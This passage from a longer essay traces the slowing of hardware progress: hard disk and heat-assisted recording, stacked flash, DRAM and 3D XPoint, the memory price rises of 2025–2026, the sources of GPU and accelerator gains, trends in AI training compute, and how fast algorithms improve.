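| 1956–1990 | Smaller versions of the original heads | 37 | 2.2 |
| Late 1990s | Magnetoresistive and giant magnetoresistive heads | over 100 | under 1 |
| Early 2000s | Refinements of these heads | 39 | 2.1 |
| 2005–2011 | Perpendicular recording | 38 | 2.2 |
| 2012–2025 | Refinements, then the first heat-assisted drives | 8.5 | 8.5 |

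The figures for the late 1990s and early 2000s come from IBM researcher Cideciyan, in *End to Tape Storage Not on Horizon*. Those for 2012–2025 come from *Data Storage Trends* (2026), by Lauhoff and Shahidi, also of IBM. The others are calculated from densities given in Scientific American and in Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*.

Early drives used one coil for both writing and reading. A passing bit induced a small voltage in the coil, and smaller bits induced smaller voltages. In the early 1990s IBM introduced a separate magnetoresistive sensor for reading, made of a metal whose electrical resistance changes slightly in a magnetic field. Physicists had by then discovered a much larger effect, giant magnetoresistance, in stacks of very thin metal layers. IBM began selling drives that used it in 1997, nine years after the discovery. These drives could read much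 smaller bits, and density more than doubled each year for a few years.

Until 2005, hard disks stored each bit with its magnetization flat along the surface. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University had shown in 1976 that standing it upright had advantages. In this arrangement, called perpendicular recording, an extra magnetic layer under the coating draws the head's field straight down through the grains. The stronger field can write on materials that hold their magnetization more firmly, so the grains can be smaller. Toshiba sold the first perpendicular drives in 2005, 29 years after Iwasaki's result, as flat recording was approaching its thermal limit. The switch rescued the trend with hardly any gap, and density kept growing at almost the same rate.

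The conflict between grain size, stability and ease of writing returned within a few years. In 2005 Kryder expected disks to reach a trillion bits per square inch in about six years, but StorageNewsletter dates the first such drive to April 2014. Density had grown by an average of 41 percent a year from 1956 to that date. In 2012 analysts cited by Advanced Television forecast 1.8 trillion bits per square inch by 2016. At the average rate since 2012, disks would have reached that density only around 2023. If density had grown by 41 percent a year after 2011, the best disks of 2025 would have held about 43 times as much per square inch as they did.

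The slowdown was expensive for anyone who had planned around Kryder's law. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) quotes the storage engineer David Rosenthal as saying that almost everyone had come to believe long-term storage was effectively free. By 2014 a disk cost about seven times what the pre-2010 trend implied.

If disk density grows by 41 percent a year and a disk costs the same to make, the price of a terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) falls by 29 percent a year. An archive that keeps the same data forever and pays the going price each year would then pay a total of about 3.4 times its first annual bill, ignoring interest. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the fall since 2012 at 13 percent a year, which raises the total to 7.7 times the first bill.

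### Heat-assisted recording

The intended successor was heat-assisted magnetic recording. The disk is coated with an iron-platinum alloy that holds its magnetism so firmly that very small grains stay stable, but no head could write on it at room temperature. A laser in the head therefore heats a tiny spot to more than 400 °C, where the alloy loses most of its resistance to being remagnetized. The head writes the bit, and the spot cools in less than a nanosecond.

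A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, but a modern disk track is only tens of nanometres wide. So engineers had to aim the laser at a tiny metal antenna that concentrates the energy, and then make the antenna and the disk surface survive years of heating.

An American patent application had described the principle in 1954, magneto-optical drives used it in the 1980s, and Sony's recordable MiniDiscs followed in 1992. It therefore had a niche use long before progress in hard disks slowed, as Kurzweil's account predicts. But those products used ordinary laser spots, so their makers never had to solve the problem that held up hard disks.

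Rosenthal (2016), in *Dr. Pangloss loves technology roadmaps*, collected the industry's earlier promises. The last row below adds a later one.

| Year of forecast | Company | Heat-assisted drives expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Seagate | 2009 |
| 2013 | Seagate | 2014 |
| 2013 | Western Digital | 2016 |
| 2016 | Seagate | 2017 |
| 2017 | Seagate | Late 2018 |

He wrote that in eight years the technology had gone "from next year to next year". He attributed the delays to the rising cost and difficulty of turning a demonstration into a product as a technology nears its physical limits.

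The promises of heat-assisted drives also made a stopgap, shingled recording, less attractive. Shingling overlaps the tracks like roof tiles, which fits more of them on a disk. But rewriting one track damages the next, so operating systems need changes to use such drives well. Rosenthal (2013) pointed out that nobody had much reason to make those changes if heat-assisted drives were only a year away, but that shingling might be the only way to achieve even modest growth if they were four or five years away.

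The first heat-assisted drives offered little improvement. Seagate supplied them only in its own storage systems and to selected customers, and Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* reported that no drive using the new energy-assisted methods held more than 20 TB, so their density was barely higher than that of ordinary drives. In March 2026, Trantham (2026), a Seagate engineer, said in the talk *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* that the company had been shipping heat-assisted drives in volume for more than 15 months. According to Rosenthal (2025), in *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, deployment began 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated the method.

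Sales then grew quickly. Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping drives of up to 44 TB in volume to two large cloud companies. By July, heat-assisted drives made up 40 percent of its shipments of high-capacity data-centre disks, according to a Chinese news report, 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026).

But the old growth rate has not returned. The capacity of Seagate's largest drives grew by about 19 percent a year from January 2024, when it launched 30 TB heat-assisted drives, to March 2026. The next increase is smaller, to 50 TB. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers will begin testing these drives in 2027 and that Seagate plans to ship them in 2028. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) lists Seagate's largest drive as 0.5 TB in 2005, 18 TB in 2020 and a projected 50 TB in 2028. Capacity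 therefore grew by 27 percent a year from 2005 to 2020 and would grow by less than 14 percent a year from 2020 to 2028. Some of the earlier growth also came from putting more disks in each drive.

Disks therefore have a successor technology, but the gap that opened with the plateau around 2010 has not closed 16 years later. Growth could speed up, since Seagate aims to go from a little over 4 TB per disk to 10 TB. Rosenthal expects some acceleration, because new technologies tend to improve fastest when they are young. Trantham says that to reach 10 TB, engineers must shrink the grains without weakening their magnetism, fly the head closer to the disk and make smaller sensors.

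Bit-patterned media, the method planned to follow, would store each bit on a single manufactured island instead of a patch of grains. The 2008 chart showed it taking over in 2013, and a later industry roadmap moved it to 2021. It is still not on sale. Trantham lists finding a cheap way to make ordered grains, a possible first step towards it, among the unsolved problems.

### Kryder and Kim's forecast for 2020

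In 2009 Kryder, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, compared disks with 13 possible replacements. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40 percent a year. On that assumption, a laptop-sized drive with two disks would hold about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40. (A news report at the time, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as 14 TB.)

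Two-disk laptop drives on sale in 2020 held 2 TB, a twentieth of the forecast. Even Seagate's largest data-centre drive, with more and larger disks, held 18 TB. The price forecast works out at $1 per terabyte, but disks cost around $30 per terabyte in 2020, as estimated from the 2025 price and the average rate of decline.

Kryder and Kim were nevertheless right in their main conclusion, that solid-state memory, which has no moving parts, would struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte. In 2020 disks were still much cheaper than flash. They were far too optimistic about disks, but most of the rival technologies also did worse than hoped. Of the 13 technologies in the study, the two they judged most promising were phase-change memory, which stores bits by heating a glassy material into different states, and a type of memory that uses electron spin to set tiny magnets. Neither has replaced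 disks or flash.

Kryder also expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. Flat flash cells did, but manufacturers found a way to continue.

### Flash goes vertical

Flash stores data as electric charge. Each cell is a transistor with an extra insulated layer beneath its gate. A high voltage drives electrons through the insulation into this layer, where they can stay for years and change the voltage at which the transistor turns on. A cell can hold two, three or four bits if the chip distinguishes several levels of charge.

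Until about 2013, manufacturers fitted more cells onto a flash chip by shrinking the cells, which lay in a single layer. The smallest of these were eventually about 15 nanometres wide and held so few electrons that losing a few could corrupt the data. Neighbouring cells also interfered with one another. In 2013 Samsung began mass-producing chips with 24 layers of cells, and by 2025 the tallest chips had more than 300.

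Stacking saves money because the factory doesn't have to print each layer separately. It deposits the layers one after another, etches deep holes through many of them at once and lines the holes with the material that stores charge. Each hole contains one cell per layer. The cells can be wider than those in the last flat chips, so they hold more electrons and keep their data more reliably.

Lauhoff and Shahidi report that the number of bits per square inch of flash grew by 31 percent a year from 2012 to 2025 and reached almost nine times the density of disks. Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, describes steady growth of 30 percent a year since about 2010. Stacking therefore arrived in time to prevent a visible plateau in density. But the price per terabyte fell by only 17 percent a year, when it would have fallen by 24 percent if a square inch of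 chip had cost the same throughout. Taller stacks take longer to make and require more equipment. Rosenthal also notes that both stacking and storing several bits per cell have limits.

### Whether flash rescued disks

In 2005 Kryder expected small hard disks to replace flash cards and spread into phones and cameras. Flash replaced small disks instead. It has no moving parts, survives being dropped and finds data in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while a disk takes around a hundredth. A phone needs only a modest amount of storage, so these advantages mattered more to buyers than the price per terabyte.

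Data centres are different because they store far more data and use much of it only occasionally. In 2016 an executive at the flash maker SanDisk predicted that flash would "very soon" be cheaper than disks. Rosenthal disagreed. He argued that a factory for stacked flash could cost $10 billion, and that nobody would build enough of them to replace disks because the investment would not pay off.

He has been right so far. In 2025 flash cost about $70 per terabyte and disks about $15. Judging by average price declines since 2012, flash had gone from roughly nine times the price of disk to just under five times. If both prices kept falling at those rates, flash would take another three decades to match the price of disk.

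Disk makers report that most data-centre storage is still on disks. Western Digital puts the share at 81 percent, and Seagate's *The AI era doesnt run on compute alone* gives about 87 percent for large cloud companies. Both firms have an interest in a high figure, but IBM's shipment data also show disks ahead, with competing flash drives holding only about 30 percent as many bits as the disks shipped in the same year. StorageNewsletter's *SNL Facts 2025* (2026) adds that steep price rises have slowed the expected move to flash.

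Flash replaced disks for some uses and performed better in them, but it did not restore the old trend in the cost of storing large amounts of data. It made laptops start much faster. Archives that buy storage by the terabyte got little help from it because flash always cost more than disk.

### DRAM's slowdown

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data and programs a computer is using. Before leading the work on transistor scaling, Dennard invented DRAM's basic cell, which pairs one transistor with one capacitor. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

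A cell's capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so it cannot shrink in proportion to the transistor. Manufacturers have made it narrower and taller instead, and it is now dozens of times as tall as it is wide. Such capacitors are hard to etch evenly and can lean into one another.

The capacity of a DRAM chip once quadrupled every three years, but it now doubles only every four or five. Chips with 8 billion bits were on sale in 2014, followed by 16 billion around 2019 and 32 billion in 2023. Hennessy and Patterson had doubted in their textbook that 32-billion-bit chips would ever appear, which was too pessimistic, though they were right about the slowdown. Prices have also fallen more slowly. AI Impacts estimated that the price of a gigabyte fell tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, but that at the rate since 2010 a tenfold drop would take about 14 years.

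Manufacturers are trying to stack DRAM cells as they did flash cells. Stacking DRAM is harder because each cell needs its own capacitor and a transistor that leaks very little. No successor yet sells in volume as a computer's main memory.

### Bubble memory and 3D XPoint

Two heavily promoted kinds of memory reached the market but failed to replace established ones. Bubble memory, which Bell Laboratories invented in the 1960s, stored bits as small magnetised circles in a film of garnet. A rotating magnetic field moved the circles past a fixed reader, so the device had no moving parts. Intel, Texas Instruments and others sold it in the late 1970s. It was rugged enough for cruise missiles, but the garnet was expensive, and the data had to circulate until the right bits reached the reader. The prices of disks and ordinary memory chips were also falling faster than the price of bubble memory.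 Kryder, who had worked on bubble memory, switched to hard disks when makers of personal computers chose them.

In 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a type of memory that kept data without power and was supposed to be 1,000 times as fast as flash. They placed cells at the crossings of two sets of wires and stored each bit as a change in electrical resistance. It was widely understood to be a form of phase-change memory, one of the two technologies that Kryder and Kim had favoured. The companies intended it to fill the gap between DRAM and flash, which is cheaper but slower. Intel began selling it under the name Optane in 2017, and the first drives responded about ten times as fast as good flash drives.

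Rosenthal identified the commercial problem in 2016. A better memory can command a higher price, but its sales start low, so its manufacturing costs start high and take time to fall. He predicted that such memories would not significantly affect the cost of storage in the foreseeable future. Flash meanwhile kept getting cheaper, and programmers had little reason to rewrite software for a product with few users. Micron stopped developing 3D XPoint in 2021. Intel began closing its Optane business in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

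Lauhoff and Shahidi see no viable alternative to tape, disks and flash within ten years. They work for IBM's tape business, which would lose sales to a cheaper archive, but Rosenthal reaches a similar view. Tape is still improving faster than disks, and its density has risen 19 percent a year since 2012. Its bits are about 100 times as large as a disk's, so it is much further from the limit that disks have reached.

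### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

DRAM prices rose sharply in late 2025. Samsung charged $149 for a 32-gigabyte module in September and $239 in November, and prices kept climbing in early 2026. AI companies were buying huge amounts of memory, and manufacturers had moved production to the stacked memory attached to AI chips, which uses more silicon for each bit. The memory maker SK Hynix kept 47 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2025. A technical limit could not have caused such a sudden rise in prices, because the same factories were making much the same cells.

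Seagate's accounts let us separate the effects of demand and production costs on disk prices. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reports that in the quarter ending around the start of July 2026 the company shipped 218 exabytes (218 million terabytes), 34 percent more than a year earlier, while revenue rose 47 percent to $3.6 billion. Revenue per terabyte therefore rose from about $15.00 to $16.50. Over the same year Seagate's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 37.4 to 52.3 percent. This implies that the cost of producing a terabyte fell from about $9.40 to $7.90. The calculation is rough because some revenue comes from other products, but it shows that buyers paid more per terabyte even though each terabyte had become cheaper to produce.

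In the following quarter, revenue per terabyte reached about $19, based on figures in *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Seagate's October call with investors. An analyst on the call said the yearly decline in Seagate's production cost per terabyte had slowed from about 15 percent to a mid-single-digit rate, and the company's finance chief explained that parts it buys from other companies had become more expensive.

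Technical limits can still make a shortage last longer. When chip capacity quadrupled every three years, memory makers could meet rising demand largely by moving their factories to the next generation of chips. Now that density is growing more slowly, they have to build new factories, which takes years. Seagate has chosen not to increase the number of drives it makes, and is relying on denser disks to raise the total storage it ships by about 25 percent a year. It has already committed most of its data-centre capacity up to 2028.

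## Graphics processors and other specialised chips, 2006 to 2026

The AI companies that drove up memory prices in 2025 needed the memory for accelerators, which are chips specialised for one class of computation. Most AI accelerators descend from the graphics processor (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images for video games. GPUs restored fast performance growth for the arithmetic that neural networks use, years after growth had slowed on ordinary processors, but they helped far less with other kinds of work.

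### Why matrix arithmetic suits a graphics processor

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get one entry in the result, a computer multiplies a row of one table by a column of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. Multiplying two tables that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions in total. None of the 16.8 million results depends on another, so a chip can work on as many at once as it has circuits for. Each input also contributes to 4,096 results, so the chip can fetch it once and use it many times.

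An ordinary processor wastes most of its energy on such work. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the example of a phone processor that uses about 250 picojoules to carry out one instruction, of which adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.032. Nearly all the rest goes on fetching the instruction, interpreting it and scheduling it among others. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads this overhead across them. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021), a typical GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed of a typical general processor's, but the GPU does roughly 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. It can also move five to ten times as much data per second. Each request to memory takes longer, however, so a GPU is a poor choice for programs that jump unpredictably from one piece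 of data to another.

At first, programmers who wanted to use GPUs for science had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a set of tools for writing general programs for its GPUs. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs, cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 26 to 15.3 percent. Nvidia later estimated that AlexNet ran more than 35 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. Google designed a chip only for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), because it would otherwise have had to double its data centres to handle speech recognition.

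GPUs fit Kurzweil's account of a successor that matures in a niche, in this case video games. The slowdown in ordinary processors also made specialised chips a better investment. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many copies of a specialised chip users would need before it repaid its design costs. When ordinary processors were improving by 48 percent a year, a chip twice as fast needed about a million copies. At 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, it needed 81,000. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

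### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, showed in 2023 that the peak speed at which the company's best chip ran neural networks had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum named this trend after the company's founder, Jensen Huang. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to a newer chip, the B200. The table gives Dally's estimate of how much each kind of improvement multiplied performance.

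| Source of the gain | 2012–2023 | 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as much silicon | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Shorter number formats save energy because a multiplier has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision because their results depend on sums of many terms, and small errors in those terms partly cancel.

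Complex instructions do more arithmetic for each instruction the chip fetches. Fetching an instruction and its inputs takes a GPU about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so an instruction that does nothing else spends 95 percent of its energy on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and in the most efficient version overhead is only 16 percent of the energy. Eliminating that overhead would save at most 16 percent, so the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions cannot happen again.

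With sparsity, developers set two of every four of a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that use them. This doubles the peak speed, but only for networks that still work well with half their weights missing.

The B200 was five times as fast as the best chip of 2023. Halving the length of the numbers it processes doubled its speed, a second piece of silicon doubled it again, and better manufacturing contributed a factor of 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity added no further gain. Manufacturers can keep improving transistors, though slowly and at rising cost, and can put more silicon into each product if customers pay for it. Over the whole 12 years, better transistors and more silicon together produced only a sixfold gain, or a doubling every 4.6 years.

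Most of the remaining gains came from steps that engineers can take only once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) reported that common number formats had shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and could shrink little, if any, further. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

Dally is more hopeful and expects better formats, more sparsity and less movement of data to make chips another ten times more efficient. Nvidia's researchers have made 4-bit numbers more accurate by giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. A test chip using this method did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as Nvidia's main product of the time did. But the researchers measured it at very low voltage and with half of its inputs set to zero, and the chip covered less than a fifth of a square millimetre.

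Dally's totals also count a 4-bit operation in 2024 the same as a 32-bit operation in 2012, though it does less. Without the factor of 32 for shorter formats, the gain over 12 years is about 150-fold. That is still a doubling every 20 months, much faster than ordinary processors managed. How much of the gain to attribute to shorter formats rather than to new instructions is also a matter of judgement. Epoch AI assumes that halving a number's length doubles a chip's speed, so the move from 32 bits to 8 would account for a factor of 4, whereas Dally credits it with 16.

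### Performance per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI has estimated the performance per dollar of all the major AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processed, so that switching to shorter formats would not count as progress. After adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

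That average is almost exactly the 48 percent a year that Thompson and Spanuth give for general processors in their best period, but it covers only three years dominated by one new generation, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's longer record, from the early 2010s, shows performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year. GPUs therefore came close to rescuing the trend for buyers of matrix arithmetic, after a gap of at least eight years, counting from the stall in clock speeds to AlexNet. They did not do the same for computing in general, because their gains are measured on a narrower kind of work.

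By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip of late 2025, but part of this gap comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. For Google's chips it counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's large profit. A customer renting TPUs from Google would see less of the difference. All these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

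Estimates of energy efficiency are less consistent. Epoch AI's November overview reports that the efficiency of leading chips grows by 40 percent a year and doubles every 2.7 years, but at 40 percent a year it would double in about two. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a doubling time of two years. In the overview's own example, the B200 does about three times as much per watt as a chip from 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole machines grew by 34 percent a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Most of these doubling times are close to the 2.6 years Koomey found for ordinary processors since 2000, and longer than the 1.6 years before that.

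### More chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It divides this growth among three factors and attributes only about a quarter of it to better chips.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

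The shares are based on the logarithms of the growth rates because the three effects multiply. The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, slightly below the measured total, because developers did not disclose all three figures for every model.

Making training runs longer will soon stop helping, because a developer who trains one model for years ends up with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, which leading developers would reach around 2027 at the recent pace. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, faster and more numerous chips would together raise training computation by about 2.4-fold a year.

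Buying more chips has no such cut-off, but costs rise along with performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the leading machine's hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and its power use doubled each year. By March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. If these trends continued to June 2030, the leading machine would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Training computation can therefore grow smoothly while most of the growth comes from spending, and no new paradigm in chip design has made that spending unnecessary.

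### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) asked how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used data on 2,613 processors to estimate how fast a chip should be, given its size, power and manufacturing process. They then divided a chip's actual improvement by the improvement expected from these estimates, and called the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 1 means that designers got no more out of each transistor than before.

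Bitcoin mining is a clear example of both the gains from specialised chips and their limits. Miners compete to run one fixed calculation as often as possible. The best chips designed only for mining did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of chip area as an ordinary processor. But once miners had switched to such chips, further progress came mostly from better transistors. Performance per unit of area rose 510-fold from the first mining chips to the latest. Transistors alone would have produced a 307-fold rise, so better design contributed a factor of only about 1.7.

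GPUs drew four to six times as many frames per second after six years, but chip design contributed a factor of only 0.95 to 1.44 in five tests from three popular games. For the fastest video-decoding chips, that factor was below 1. Only neural networks, run on chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, still showed large gains from design, up to sixfold in a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured.

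They argue that "optimization gains are non-recurring," as they put it in a summary for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, because there are only so many ways to fit a given calculation onto a given number of transistors. The qualities that make a calculation worth specialising for, such as being simple, stable and highly parallel, also mean that designers soon find a nearly optimal layout.

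Their forecasts are less persuasive than their analysis of past gains. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5 nm generation, but manufacturers are now selling 2 nm chips. For neural networks on reconfigurable chips, they projected a further gain of only 2.1 to 3.4 times. The peak speed of Nvidia's chips rose 160-fold between 2017 and 2024, though these are a different kind of chip and the figure includes gains from shorter, less precise number formats and more silicon. The field was still young, and chip designers could change the calculation itself by using these formats. Dally's breakdown still supports their main argument, because the most recent fivefold gain came almost entirely from shorter formats and extra silicon.

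*Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) adds that accelerators took advantage of dark silicon, but that slower transistor shrinkage now leaves less spare area for specialised circuits.

### Gains from tuning software

Programmers can also get more out of chips they already have. In their 2020 paper *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one ordinary computer. Their final program ran more than 60,000 times as fast as their first, which was the simplest version they could write in Python.

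*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives a classroom version of the example with slightly different timings. The Python program takes 21,042 seconds, or almost six hours. Rewriting it in Java cuts this to 2,387 seconds, and rewriting it in C cuts it to 1,156. Reordering the loops so that the program reads numbers in the order they are stored in memory reduces the time to 178 seconds, and better compiler settings reduce it to 55. The program is then 385 times as fast as the Python version, but it uses only 0.3 percent of the processor's peak speed. Most of the remaining gain comes from using all the cores, working on blocks of data small enough to stay in fast memory, and using instructions that process several numbers at once.

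This gain is large but limited, because no program can run faster than the machine's peak speed. The final version of the program in the 2020 paper ran at about 40 percent of that peak, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. AI companies already tune their most important programs heavily, so they have less to gain than the example suggests. Even so, Dally reported that software alone made Nvidia's A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast at standard training tasks in two and a half years.

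### Work that specialisation leaves behind

Thompson and Spanuth identify three groups of users who get little from specialised chips. The first group has calculations that don't suit such chips. Databases, for example, would be a large market, but their work is too irregular. The second group, which includes scientists with unusual calculations, needs too few chips to repay the design costs, about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018. The third group is made up of many small users who together would be a large enough market but have no practical way to organise. Cloud companies can help this group by paying for a chip and renting it out.

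Thompson and Spanuth also warn that specialisation can slow improvement in general processors further, because users with the most demanding work stop spending money on them when they switch to accelerators. This has happened only in part. Accelerators and general processors are made in the same factories, so AI companies' spending helps pay for manufacturing processes that both use, but not for the design of faster general processors. Someone with a long sequential calculation still gains almost nothing from a better GPU.

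### Memory, packaging and linked systems

Many AI tasks are now limited more by how fast a chip can read memory than by how fast it can do arithmetic. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip running a language model has to read essentially all the weights in use from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 8 bits each and runs on one B200, which can read 8 trillion bytes a second. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.02 milliseconds at peak speed. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight several times per read.

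Computing speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, with data to 2023, found that bandwidth doubled about every four years and computing speed every 2.3. From Nvidia's best chip of 2023 to its best of 2024, peak speed rose fivefold and bandwidth about 2.4-fold. Distance is part of the problem. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits.

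Manufacturers have responded with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of short wires. The total bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, mainly because companies have bought more chips. But this memory is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that its share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The logic chips that do the arithmetic made up only 13 percent, so making them cheaper would now do little to reduce the total.

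Advanced packaging lets designers join several pieces of silicon closely enough to work as one chip. The link between the B200's two pieces carries 10 trillion bytes a second. Designers can add a third or fourth piece, but each costs about as much as the last and needs its own power. Packaging therefore raises the performance of one product much more than performance per dollar.

Larger linked systems offer more, because they address the memory problem directly. If a model is split equally across 72 chips, they can read all its weights in 1/72 of the time one chip would need, provided they can exchange results quickly enough. Nvidia's standard server of 2023 linked eight GPUs, and its 2024 rack links 72. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown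 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power had therefore become about 1.8 times as useful for this work, on a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Further gains of this kind depend on how much arithmetic capacity is still idle while waiting for data. Once the circuits are busy, doubling the number of chips doubles the output and roughly doubles the cost.

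## Algorithms, 1947 to 2026

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. A better algorithm reduces the number of steps a chip has to take, whereas tuning a program helps the chip get through them faster. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which planners still use to find the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. Since then, researchers have found a series of better algorithms for some problems, but algorithms for about half of the problems that textbooks treat as important have improved little or not at all.

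### 113 families of algorithms

That estimate comes from Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), which draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each containing algorithms that solve the same problem and guarantee an exact answer. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced how steeply the number of steps rises with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. Going from n² steps to n would count, but going from 4n to 2n would not.

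The gain from such an improvement depends on n. Nearest-neighbour search, for example, finds which of n items is most similar to a given one. Checking every item takes n steps, while a better method takes about log₂ n, the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. With 100 items, the better method takes about 7 steps instead of 100 and is 15 times as fast. With 100 million items, it takes about 27 steps and is almost 4 million times as fast.

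Sherry and Thompson therefore compared algorithms with hardware at several problem sizes. They measured hardware by the growth in processor test scores from 1978 to 2017, as recorded by Hennessy and Patterson.

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement in the median family (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28 |

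The median family improved as fast as hardware only when n was above about a trillion. But 14 percent of families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In these, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, meaning each extra item multiplied the number of steps, and a later one did not. One such problem is arranging records in a tree so that searches are as short as possible. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the time from exponential to n³, and the same year two other researchers cut it to n log n, which is still the best known for an exact method.

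Yearly averages misrepresent such a history because they spread one or two sudden gains over several decades. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Someone who needed a faster algorithm for a particular problem could easily wait a whole career without getting one.

Progress in algorithms also did not speed up to make up for slower progress in processors. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already as good as mathematics allows and that the easier discoveries had been made. Researchers may also have turned to approximate methods, which are faster but don't guarantee a perfect answer. This changes the measure of progress, but it may serve users just as well if they can accept an approximate answer.

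### Solvers in practice

Worst-case step counts leave out much of what users experience. Companies use mixed-integer programming to find the best plan when some choices must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on each route. A solver first ignores that requirement, which leaves a linear program that the simplex method can solve. If the answer is 2.5 aircraft for a route, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most two and another with at least three, and repeats the process on each. It saves time by adding constraints that rule out fractional answers and by dropping any version that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

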